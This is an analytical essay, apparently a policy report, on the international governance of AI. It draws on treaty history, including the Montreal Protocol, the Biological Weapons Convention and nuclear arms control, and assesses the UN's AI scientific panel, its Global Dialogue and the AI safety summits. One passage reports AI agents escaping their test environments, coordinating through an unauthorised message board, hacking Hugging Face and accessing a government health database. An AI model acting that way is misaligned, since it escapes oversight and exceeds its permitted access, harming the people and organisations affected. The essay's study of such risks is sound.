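In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within a few years. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework convention that committed them to cooperate on research but required no cuts in CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

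Talks on binding limits began in December 1986 and took nine months. The resulting Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. This was too little to protect the ozone layer, but the members kept tightening the limits. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and in 1992 industrial countries brought their own deadline forward to 1996.

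Every UN member has since joined the Montreal Protocol. Citizens for Global Solutions, a campaign group, puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at about 99%. It gives much of the credit to a fund that helped poorer countries pay for the change and to the extra time those countries received, both of which also made the agreement easier to accept as fair. The protocol had some force too, because it bars members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members.

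Cheating is hard to hide for long because CFCs end up in air that anyone can sample, but one violation still took about six years to come to light. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

Ozone depletion was unusually easy to address in one respect, because a small number of companies made most of the CFCs and cheap substitutes arrived quickly. The largest producer, DuPont, endorsed international limits in 1986. Frontier AI also comes from a small number of companies, but none of them has a safe substitute that would bring the same profits or military advantages.

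### Biological weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons in war but let countries make and store them. In 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme, partly because his advisers considered the weapons unreliable and the United States already had a nuclear deterrent. This helped states agree on the 1972 convention, which banned developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons.

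The convention had no inspectors. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto an investigation of itself. The Soviet Union joined and then secretly expanded its programme, partly behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992, 17 years after the convention came into force, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

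The convention therefore failed on knowledge and enforcement, even though nearly every country belongs to it. Its members spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets, the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The convention has done better as a norm, since no government now openly claims a right to have such weapons.

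The case of synthetic DNA suggests that a legal mandate can achieve little without agreement among governments. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that the convention and a Security Council resolution already provide a legal basis for screening DNA orders worldwide. Governments would only have to clarify that these rules require screening, but according to the article, even that would probably be difficult in the present political climate.

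### Nuclear accidents

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after radiation alarms had gone off at a power station in Sweden. By 26 September, states meeting at the IAEA had adopted two conventions. One required countries to warn others about accidents that could affect them, and the other set out how countries could ask for and offer help. The convention on warnings came into force a month later.

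The drafters could draw on the IAEA's existing members, lawyers and nuclear experts, and on non-binding guidelines that its experts had written on both subjects after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in the United States. The duties were also light, since a government gives up little by promising to warn its neighbours about radioactive fallout. Governments might give up similarly little by agreeing to report serious AI accidents.

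Rules on how to run reactors took far longer. States adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in 1994, and it came into force in 1996, ten years after Chernobyl. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports and has no penalties.

The warning system depends heavily on states being honest. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source. The amounts reaching other countries were too small to harm anyone, so the convention may not have required a warning. But other states could do little except publish their measurements, and much the same would have been true after a more dangerous leak.

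### Does it take a crisis?

Chesterman argues that major institutional change needs a crisis, citing the two world wars and Hiroshima, which he treats as the origin of the IAEA. Chatham House, the London think tank, similarly cites Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crisis to argue that a crisis can weaken vetoes and make coordination possible because doing nothing becomes unacceptable.

The ozone case fits this claim badly, and Chesterman himself mentions it as an example of swift action. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention before they knew of the ozone hole. The hole alarmed people during the later talks, but scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused it. The expedition that largely settled the question announced its findings two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the protocol as preventive action.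 One could call the hole a crisis, but if an alarming scientific paper counts as a crisis, the claim no longer rules out much.

The Biological Weapons Convention did not follow a disaster either. But neither treaty reorganised world politics as the United Nations did, so Chesterman's claim may still hold for changes on that scale. A treaty on one danger seems to need less of a shock. This matters for AI because proposals range from giving an international body control over the whole industry to only requiring countries to report accidents.

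Crises often fail to produce institutions. The Baruch Plan failed despite the bombing of Hiroshima, and the IAEA opened only 12 years after the bombing, with much weaker powers than the plan had proposed. Covid-19 killed millions of people from 2020, but the World Health Organization's members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left a central part on sharing pathogens for later. Lists of successful institutions leave out crises that led to nothing, so they are not enough to measure how much crises help.

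A crisis can also destroy institutions. *What Kills International Organizations?* examines organisations between 1815 and 2016 and finds that outside shocks are a leading factor in their termination. The Second World War ended the League of Nations and led to the creation of its successor, the United Nations. Chatham House concedes that crises have not reliably led to good governance, and thinks the quality of the governance that follows depends on what people prepared beforehand.

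### The Washington Naval Treaty

Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, puts more weight on incentives than on alarm. He thinks a meaningful agreement before powerful AI arrives is nearly impossible because the main countries do not yet want the same things. His historical example is the naval race that continued after the First World War. Its expense was obvious to everyone, but the powers agreed to stop only in 1922, when Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more naval power.

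The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It allowed Britain and the United States five tons of battleships each for every three it allowed Japan. The five countries scrapped ships and agreed not to start new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. They needed no inspectors, because a battleship took years to build and was very hard to hide.

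The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but not the number of cruisers, so navies competed by building cruisers until Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit those too in 1930. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

This history supports Leicht's claim, since the agreement began when the countries' interests allowed it and ended when Japan's changed. The Baruch Plan fits as well. But the claim is hard to disprove, because whenever states sign a treaty, a historian can usually find some interest that had shifted shortly before. A fair test would have to identify the shift before the treaty is signed.

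The Vienna Convention is the closest thing to a counterexample. Governments could not agree to cut CFCs in 1985, so the treaty they signed required no cuts. It still gave them a place to meet, a joint research effort and a procedure for adding protocols, and they agreed on cuts two and a half years later. Leicht therefore seems right about early agreements that impose heavy costs, but his pessimism applies less well to early forums.

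He also thinks governments will change their minds about AI repeatedly during any long negotiation. A compromise reached when officials were worried about deepfakes might fail once their leaders were worried about military power. He would rather prepare short, narrow proposals that leaders could adopt during a crisis. The Chernobyl conventions are good evidence for this approach, since their drafters had such material ready. His own model is the 2015 deal limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which had a narrow purpose and broad support but, he acknowledges, did not last.

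The United States and Britain were also roughly equal at sea in 1922, and neither expected to win the naval race outright at an acceptable price. By contrast, a government with a decisive lead in AI might have little reason to sign an agreement.

### How far does the nuclear comparison reach?

Writers on AI cite nuclear weapons more than any other precedent when they discuss catastrophic risks and international security. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. According to these works, the comparison is most convincing on the scale of possible harm, the mixture of civilian and military uses, and the strategic advantage that both technologies offer.

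They also describe several places where it breaks down:

- AI is largely software, which is harder to monitor than uranium and can be copied.
- AI develops faster, and its path is harder to predict.
- Private companies lead the work, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from early on.
- Experts and governments disagree more about the danger than they did after Hiroshima.

A shared view of AI's dangers would probably help, but it would not be enough. In 1946, governments largely agreed that atomic bombs were terrible, but they disagreed about what to do, and the Baruch Plan failed.

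The difference between software and uranium matters more, although some researchers think inspectors can partly overcome it by tracking chips. One work in the review argues that chip tracking could make an AI treaty about as difficult to verify as a nuclear one, provided governments develop the methods in time. Another agrees with the reasoning for controlling a scarce input but notes that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation, and that the release of a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Because of these limits, most of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" also warn against simply copying the agency.

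Hatz's main conclusion is that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, warn against old mistakes and make it possible to discuss radical ideas. For example, Soviet spies learned many of the secrets of Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the atomic bomb. From this, the philosopher Toby Ord infers that an AI developer could not count on secrecy to keep rivals far behind while it worked on safety at the last minute.

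This is a fair defence of reading nuclear history, but even a warning depends on the two cases being similar. If AI is too different for nuclear successes to carry over, the failures might not either. The Baruch Plan is a warning about AI only if today's governments would also reject a deal that locked in a rival's lead. That seems likely because their incentives are similar to those of governments at the time.

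The review's selection criteria also favor works that draw lessons from the nuclear record. Hatz left out works that made no recommendations for AI or did not engage closely enough with a nuclear case. Someone who looked briefly at the nuclear record and found no lessons in it would probably not appear among the 43.

### How often do treaties work?

Famous cases are a poor guide to how treaties usually turn out. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), Steven Hoffman and colleagues tried to find out by combining the existing statistical studies. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, according to Democracy Without Borders, which published Hoffman's own summary. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, and 82 were good enough to combine in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. The analysis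 covered 53 treaties, as Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the effects their members intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect on average. A few were associated with harm. For instance, child labour tended to increase after countries joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child.

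Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty feature negotiators can choose that seemed to help. Enforcement here means that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. They also found signs that treaties negotiated by fewer countries worked better, perhaps because large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it.

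The result on enforcement suggests that inspecting AI would achieve little if states caught breaking the rules faced no consequences. It does not show that inspections are useless, because "oversight" can mean anything from reading governments' own reports to measuring plutonium, and an average may hide large differences in the effects of these activities.

Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties with "no measurable effect" may have either failed or not been studied well enough. The 53 treaties are also a tiny share of the world's more than 250,000, although many of the rest are minor or involve only two countries. An average effect near zero could also reflect a few great successes, such as the Montreal Protocol, and many failures.

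The method of combining the studies has a limit too. The researchers converted each result to a *Z* score:

*Z* = estimated effect / standard error

The standard error measures how uncertain the estimate is. Suppose a small study finds that a treaty cut pollution by 6%, with a standard error of 3%. Its *Z* score is 6% divided by 3%, or 2. A larger study of another treaty finds a cut of only 2%, but its standard error is 0.5%, so its *Z* score is higher, at 4. *Z* scores make it possible to compare studies of pollution with studies of child labour, but they show how clearly an effect stands out from chance more than how large it is.

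Studies found larger effects at the time of signing than at ratification or later. Poirier and Hoffman think negotiations may change how governments behave, as officials meet and the public pays attention. If so, a forum could be useful even if it produced a weak text. But governments might also have changed their policies shortly before signing so that they could sign without breaking the rules.

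### Active, dormant and dead organisations

A new forum could also fail by fading away. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013 and classed about 52% as alive, 38% as "zombies" and 10% as dead. The figures combine observations from many years, so they describe the whole period, not only the organisations that existed at the end.

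Gray counted an organisation as alive if it met at least once a year and its members traded at least as much as their wealth, distance and shared language would predict. It was a zombie if it met but its members traded less than that, and dead if it was inactive or missing from the standard yearbook of international organisations. An organisation could also revive, as the Arab Maghreb Union did after the Arab Spring, following 18 years without a full meeting.

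Organisations did better when their staff had real independence and worked in a city where skilled people wanted to live. Gray measured a city's appeal by the extra pay that American diplomats receive for living in difficult places. The Caribbean trade body CARICOM is based in Georgetown, Guyana, and a report it commissioned described trouble filling senior posts. An AI body would have more severe trouble, since it would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

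Supporters of existing institutions sometimes worry that new ones will draw talent and attention away from them. Gray expected organisations to be less healthy where many similar ones operated in the same region, but her main results showed no clear effect. This is mildly reassuring for proposals to create a new forum, though competition between trade bodies may not be much like competition for AI experts.

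The 38% figure covers only economic organisations, so it does not describe all international bodies, and trade is a narrow measure of success. The West African body ECOWAS, for example, made little progress on trade but became an important peacekeeper. Some security organisations exist to wait for emergencies. An AI crisis forum might look dormant for years and still be doing its job if governments could call it together within hours. In a later policy brief, Gray compares each organisation's meetings and activities with its own past and adds a separate category for organisations that are changing.

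Economic organisations may also cease to exist less often than others. Across all fields, 218 of the 561 international organisations (39%) that states have created since 1815 no longer exist. Some of these merged with another body or were replaced by a successor, so their end does not always mean they failed.

Activity does not guarantee success either. Talks on a global treaty against plastic pollution collapsed in August 2025 after 12 days without progress on the text. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports two researchers' view that environmental treaties suffer from "institutional paralysis", with many meetings and decisions but little effect on the world.

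### States that sign what they already meant to do

All these studies face a selection effect, because countries choose which treaties to join. Suppose the countries that sign a pollution treaty then cut their emissions by 30%, while those that stay out cut theirs by 5%. The treaty would seem to have cut emissions by 25 percentage points. But if the signatories had already planned to cut emissions by 26%, the treaty's real effect on them was only 4 points.

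Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Governments often negotiate treaties about their hardest problems, so comparing problems with and without treaties can make a helpful treaty look harmful. Some repressive governments may also sign human rights treaties to win diplomatic approval without intending to change. The Convention on the Rights of the Child is especially hard to assess because every UN member except the United States has joined it, leaving almost no non-members for comparison.

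Political scientists have debated one example, the legal commitment that members of the International Monetary Fund can make not to restrict payments for imports and similar transactions. Countries that have made this commitment restrict payments less often. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that much of the difference arises because the countries that commit were already inclined to keep payments open. Beth Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied that such countries are more likely to commit, but that committing also changes their behaviour, according to PoliSciData's *New View on Treaty Effects*.

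The result on enforcement may have the same problem, because governments accept penalties more readily when they expect to obey. Adding penalties to a treaty that governments intended to break might only make them refuse to join.

But selection can be useful in an AI agreement. In the assurance game described earlier, each state would hold back if it believed its rival would too. A treaty that was easy for a restrained state to join but hard for a racing one would help each state tell which kind its rival was. The Biological Weapons Convention did not do this because it had no inspections. The United States joined after giving up its weapons and the Soviet Union joined while planning to make more, yet their signatures looked the same. A state that opened its data centres to inspectors would give better evidence of its intentions.

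### What history can show about a faster danger

Diplomacy need not take as long as it did in these cases. For much of the 31 years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the superpowers had no common interest in such a treaty. If AI's dangers became obvious sooner, governments might also agree sooner. The Chernobyl conventions show that governments can create a binding rule in six months when they have a forum, a draft and a modest goal. No case here shows them accepting intrusive inspections or giving up a major military advantage nearly that fast.

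Even the quick cases look slow compared with recent AI progress. At the latest rate reported by the United Nations scientific panel, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.5 in the six months that the first Chernobyl convention took. It would grow by a factor of about 43 in the 25 months between the start of talks on the Montreal Protocol and its entry into force.

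Governments also had time to correct their mistakes because what they were regulating hardly changed. CFC molecules were the same in 1992 as in 1974, so negotiators could tighten the limits without redefining what they covered. After its failure in Iraq, the IAEA could spend several years improving its inspections because the physics of uranium enrichment had not changed. An AI inspectorate that took six years to learn from a failure would be applying its lessons to very different systems.

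The record probably also makes past institutions look safer than they were, because a nuclear war in 1962 might have left few historians to write about the failure of arms control. The world survived with no Non-Proliferation Treaty in force and with inspections that covered very little, but it may have been partly lucky. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the world can safely act as slowly on transformative AI.

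## Observation: what the United Nations bodies on AI have done

In 2025 the United Nations set up two bodies on AI, a scientific panel and a yearly meeting open to every member state. Anyone who calls for a new global forum now has to explain what the yearly meeting lacks. By late 2026 the meeting had taken place only once, and the panel had published one preliminary report and begun a series of briefs.

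### From an advisory body to a resolution

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed 39 experts to a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), examined seven leading initiatives outside the UN, including the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the declaration from the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain. Seven countries had taken part in all of them. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had taken part in none, most of them in the global South.

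The Advisory Body proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, a fund and a small UN office for AI. It did not propose an agency with powers to inspect or punish, though it thought states might need one if the risks grew more serious.

Days later, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology in which they promised to create the panel and the dialogue. They took another eleven months to agree on the details. The General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations.

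| Body | Task | Members | Term | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level Advisory Body on AI | Recommend how to govern AI internationally | 39 experts chosen by the Secretary-General | October 2023 to September 2024 | Could only advise |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Assess existing research in a yearly report and shorter briefs | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly, serving in a personal capacity | Three years | No military AI and no policy prescriptions |
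| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Discuss cooperation and share experience | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society taking part | Yearly, with sessions set for 2026 and 2027 | No military AI and no power to regulate or enforce |

The panel's members come from all five of the UN's regional groups. China, Germany and the United States have two each, and no other country has more than one. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. According to Euronews (2026), Guterres argued that the panel would let countries take part in the debate on an equal footing whatever their technical capacity.

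### A report without recommendations

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to its *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. The report also describes a concentrated industry, in which American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese ones 35, and the rest of the world 13. The panel found more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company codes, but very little evidence about which work.

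The panel's mandate requires it to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", a formula it shares with the climate panel. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented the report as a common baseline for all governments, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. The advice came from Guterres, who said at the launch, "My message to governments is simple: do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

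This restraint is useful because a panel that told the United States or China to slow its companies down would soon be arguing about politics, and governments that disliked the advice could dismiss the science along with it. But the United Nations panel describes existing meetings between developers, governments and scientists as partial and ad hoc, and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". That comes close to a recommendation, and it favours the organisation that created the panel.

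The mandate also has a large gap because the resolution excludes military uses. The panel therefore did not assess autonomous weapons, or chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces. The line between military and civilian uses is hard to draw for a general-purpose model. For example, the Claude model that Anthropic and the US Department of Defense clashed over is also a commercial product.

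### Is the panel independent?

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown its independence (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). One of them, Dignum, had sat on the Advisory Body that proposed the panel. They objected mainly to missing information and did not doubt the panel members' integrity. The report names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it contains no declarations of members' interests. At least two panel members were working for large AI developers when the UN announced their names. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) lists a senior director at Google DeepMind and a principal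 research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory.

Tucker and colleagues also think the report understates disagreement. Forty experts from different fields and regions must have disagreed about a lot, and the panel's mandate includes recording disagreements as well as consensus. They add that the panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems but then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. This last complaint is fair but hard to act on. The panel has no laboratory and no right to examine anyone's models, so it has to use evidence from people who do have access, though it could at least have said how far it trusted each source.

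Independence from governments is a separate problem. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, so they can weaken the wording. The AI panel reports that it had full discretion over its text. But the climate panel's assembly of member states also sets its rules of procedure, including those on conflicts of interest. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. The AI panel may therefore have gained freedom from government editing in exchange for having no settled rules on conflicts of interest.

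The consequences of that gap became clearer in September. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Such ties don't prove that anyone slanted the findings, and Tucker and colleagues had stressed in July that they were not alleging capture. But the ties give a government that dislikes the findings an easy reason to ignore them. The panel could partly remedy this at little expense by publishing each member's interests in a searchable database, as the European Medicines Agency does for its experts. Tucker and colleagues also propose a standing committee to decide when members must step aside.

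### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people came, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and people from more than 1,000 organisations, according to the official summary as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, released that summary on 8 September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw views converging:

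- AI holds great promise, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and countries build the capacity to use it well.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so poorer countries need investment and help.
- Everyone involved must respect human rights throughout AI's life cycle, and protect children in particular.
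- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Any delegation seems unlikely to object to these four areas. The organisers had proposed safe, secure and trustworthy AI as one of the meeting's themes, but none of the areas mentions loss of control, limits on frontier AI, inspections or the reporting of accidents. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, had suggested six results to aim for, including a shared framework for evaluating frontier AI and a paper on how to make the many institutions fit together. The four areas include neither, though the centre had expected the work to take two Dialogues.

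In *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Yohannes Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns found few shared premises in the delegations' statements. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance grounded in human rights law. Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China (a large bloc of developing countries) did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom in their statements. Many speakers wanted some coordination of rules but said little about which forum should stop AI development from becoming a danger to peace. The only recurring theme was access to AI, along with the ability to govern it.

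Counting what a short speech omits is a rough way to find disagreement. Japan signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which is largely about human rights, in 2025, so its silence on human rights in Geneva hardly means that it rejects them. The finding about security is more worrying because it concerns what the statements as a whole lacked. Governments that mostly do not build frontier AI have good reason to care first about getting access to it. Some of them could also discuss its dangers during three years of summits elsewhere, although many were not invited.

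Joris de Mooij, a researcher at New York University's Center on International Cooperation, defends the process in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). He argues that the first cycle set up a universal process and tested its format, and that the second will have to go further. He accepts that including every country makes substantial agreement harder. This is a reasonable defence of a first meeting. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that López told reporters beforehand that the process aimed at tangible outcomes, but she did not promise them all for July.

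The defence will no longer apply in 2027. On 16 October the General Assembly's president named the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis as co-chairs of the second Dialogue, which will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May. This time, as de Mooij explains in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs must also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities, in time for a review of the Compact in September 2027. They start from a summary that records that governments still differ over the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance. A text that repeated the four areas would technically meet the requirement, but one that asked members to report serious AI accidents would be better evidence that the forum works.

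### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN has a much older forum on one military use of AI, autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on arms such as mines and incendiary weapons, began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. In 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. By the end of 2025 they had several draft texts but no treaty, although Guterres had called for a binding one by 2026.

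The group decides by consensus, so a single member can block a result. States did reach consensus under the same convention in 1995, when they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people before armies had put them into service. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas the leading military powers are investing heavily in autonomous weapons and drones. This fits the earlier cases in which governments gave up weapons more easily when they expected little from them.

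Supporters of a treaty have also turned to the General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea opposed. The vote shows how isolated the opponents are, but the resolution cannot bind them. The Dialogue could face the same choice between a text that everyone accepts and a stronger one that the most important states ignore.

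The comparison is limited because the weapons talks aim at a legal ban or limits, while the Dialogue aims at something much looser. Still, the weapons talks are evidence against the idea that governments will agree if a forum meets for long enough.

### The United States and the Security Council

The United States has taken part in the UN's AI work but opposes giving the UN authority over AI. It let Resolution 79/325 pass by consensus. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

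Interest from other countries grew quickly over the same period. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 128 of 194 speakers raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 23 September, France used its Security Council presidency to hold a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Council had discussed AI before, but this was its first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control.

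Shortly before the ministers met, the scientific panel published a brief on a July incident in which AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Kratsios nevertheless warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China, which is backing its own World AI Cooperation Organization, took the opposite position.

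The Security Council could in theory give the UN the enforcement powers that the panel and the Dialogue lack. But almost all leading AI developers are based in the United States and China, which can each veto the Council's decisions. The Council could therefore act against a small state that sheltered a dangerous AI project, but not against the states most likely to have one.

American opposition also affects whether new bodies would do better than old ones. The panel and the Dialogue are new, and their designers gave them no power over any country, but the United States still voted against one and warned about where the other might lead. A different new body would probably meet the same resistance if its members could outvote the United States. The United States has been more willing to deal directly with China, and the two countries reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents that September.

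### The call from Barbados

Guterres has called for further international action on AI as his term nears its end. In July he told the Geneva meeting that the world needed a global mechanism for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). On 23 November, at an AI safety summit that Barbados and the UN held in Bridgetown, he asked member states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent and credible oversight, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported.

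The UN chief suggested that countries begin by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from each other. These subjects are similar to those missing from the four areas of convergence in July.

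The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, was less ambitious about risk. It urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, reported that participants had also urged support for an international effort to keep frontier models under human control. They proposed regional pools of AI chips so that every country could have a basic level of computing power. Access and safety can support each other, because a country that cannot run or test a model cannot check its developer's claims about it. But efforts on the two can also compete for the same money and diplomatic attention.

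A modest agreement is possible within a year, as the Chernobyl conventions showed. But their drafters had guidelines to work from and the support of every major nuclear power. Guterres cannot open negotiations himself, and he leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so the deadline will pass to a successor who did not choose it.

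### Scoring the UN bodies

| Test | Panel | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fairly good | Poor so far |
| Coverage | Good for civilian AI, none for military AI | Very good for states, weak for companies |
| Knowledge | Good on public research, poor on secret projects | Depends on the panel and on what members volunteer |
| Enforcement | Not part of its job | None |
| Legitimacy | Good, but damaged by undisclosed interests | Good among governments, less certain among the public |

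**Speed.** The panel wrote its first report in about three months and published its brief on the OpenAI agents about two months after the incident. Governments were much slower, taking more than 21 months to get from the Compact to the first Dialogue. At the latest rate on the panel's chart, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete grows about 25-fold in that time. The bodies now exist, so that delay won't need to be repeated, but the Dialogue meets for two days a year and its mandate doesn't provide for emergency sessions.

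**Coverage.** The Dialogue in Geneva drew many countries that had taken part in none of the seven earlier initiatives. There were 118 such UN members, and the other 75 had taken part in at least one. Even if all 75 attended, at least 88 or so of the 163 delegations must have come from the 118, allowing for a few from outside the UN's membership. No smaller forum could match that coverage. However, the United States alone produced 55% of the notable models of 2025, and its government opposes giving the UN any authority over them. Companies may attend the Dialogue, but attending places no duties on them.

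The panel can gather scattered research for governments that have few experts of their own, and this may be its most valuable work. It cannot demand documents or enter a data centre. If a company automated most of its AI research in secret, the panel would probably learn of it from a journalist, a whistleblower or the company itself.

**Enforcement.** The United Nations states that the Dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body". No other UN body has taken on that role, so the UN's institutions as a whole fail this test.

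**Legitimacy.** Every government has a seat, which is an important gain after years of invitation-only meetings. It is less clear whether ordinary people have gained any influence. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and campaigners, reported that participants in a workshop straight after the Dialogue concluded that international bodies had created places to exchange views but had not explained how those views affect decisions.

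These scores describe bodies less than a year into their work, and some of the scores could change quickly. The UN's climate panel, founded in 1988, had produced no report and led to no treaty after its first year, yet its 1990 assessment helped governments negotiate the framework convention of 1992. Emissions kept rising for decades after that, so even a forum that produces a treaty may not solve the problem. It is not yet known whether any government has changed a law or a decision because of the AI panel's report. It is also too early to tell whether the 163 delegations came to Geneva because they intend to cooperate or because attending required so little of them.

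## Observation: what small-group, bilateral and company arrangements have done

Most international work on AI takes place outside the UN. Since 2023, governments have set up summits, clubs, a network of testing institutes and a crisis channel, and the heads of several AI companies have asked for a slowdown. Many of these arrangements include the countries or companies that build frontier AI, but hardly any are binding.

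### The summits, from safety to impact

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. The governments also commissioned the scientific review that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

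At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next one. Each would state the level of risk it considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, as the next summit approached, so the deadline seems to have had some effect even without a penalty for missing it. But each company chose its own limits and can change them.

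The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the next summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, with more emphasis on development and access to AI. Dozens of countries, again including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration.

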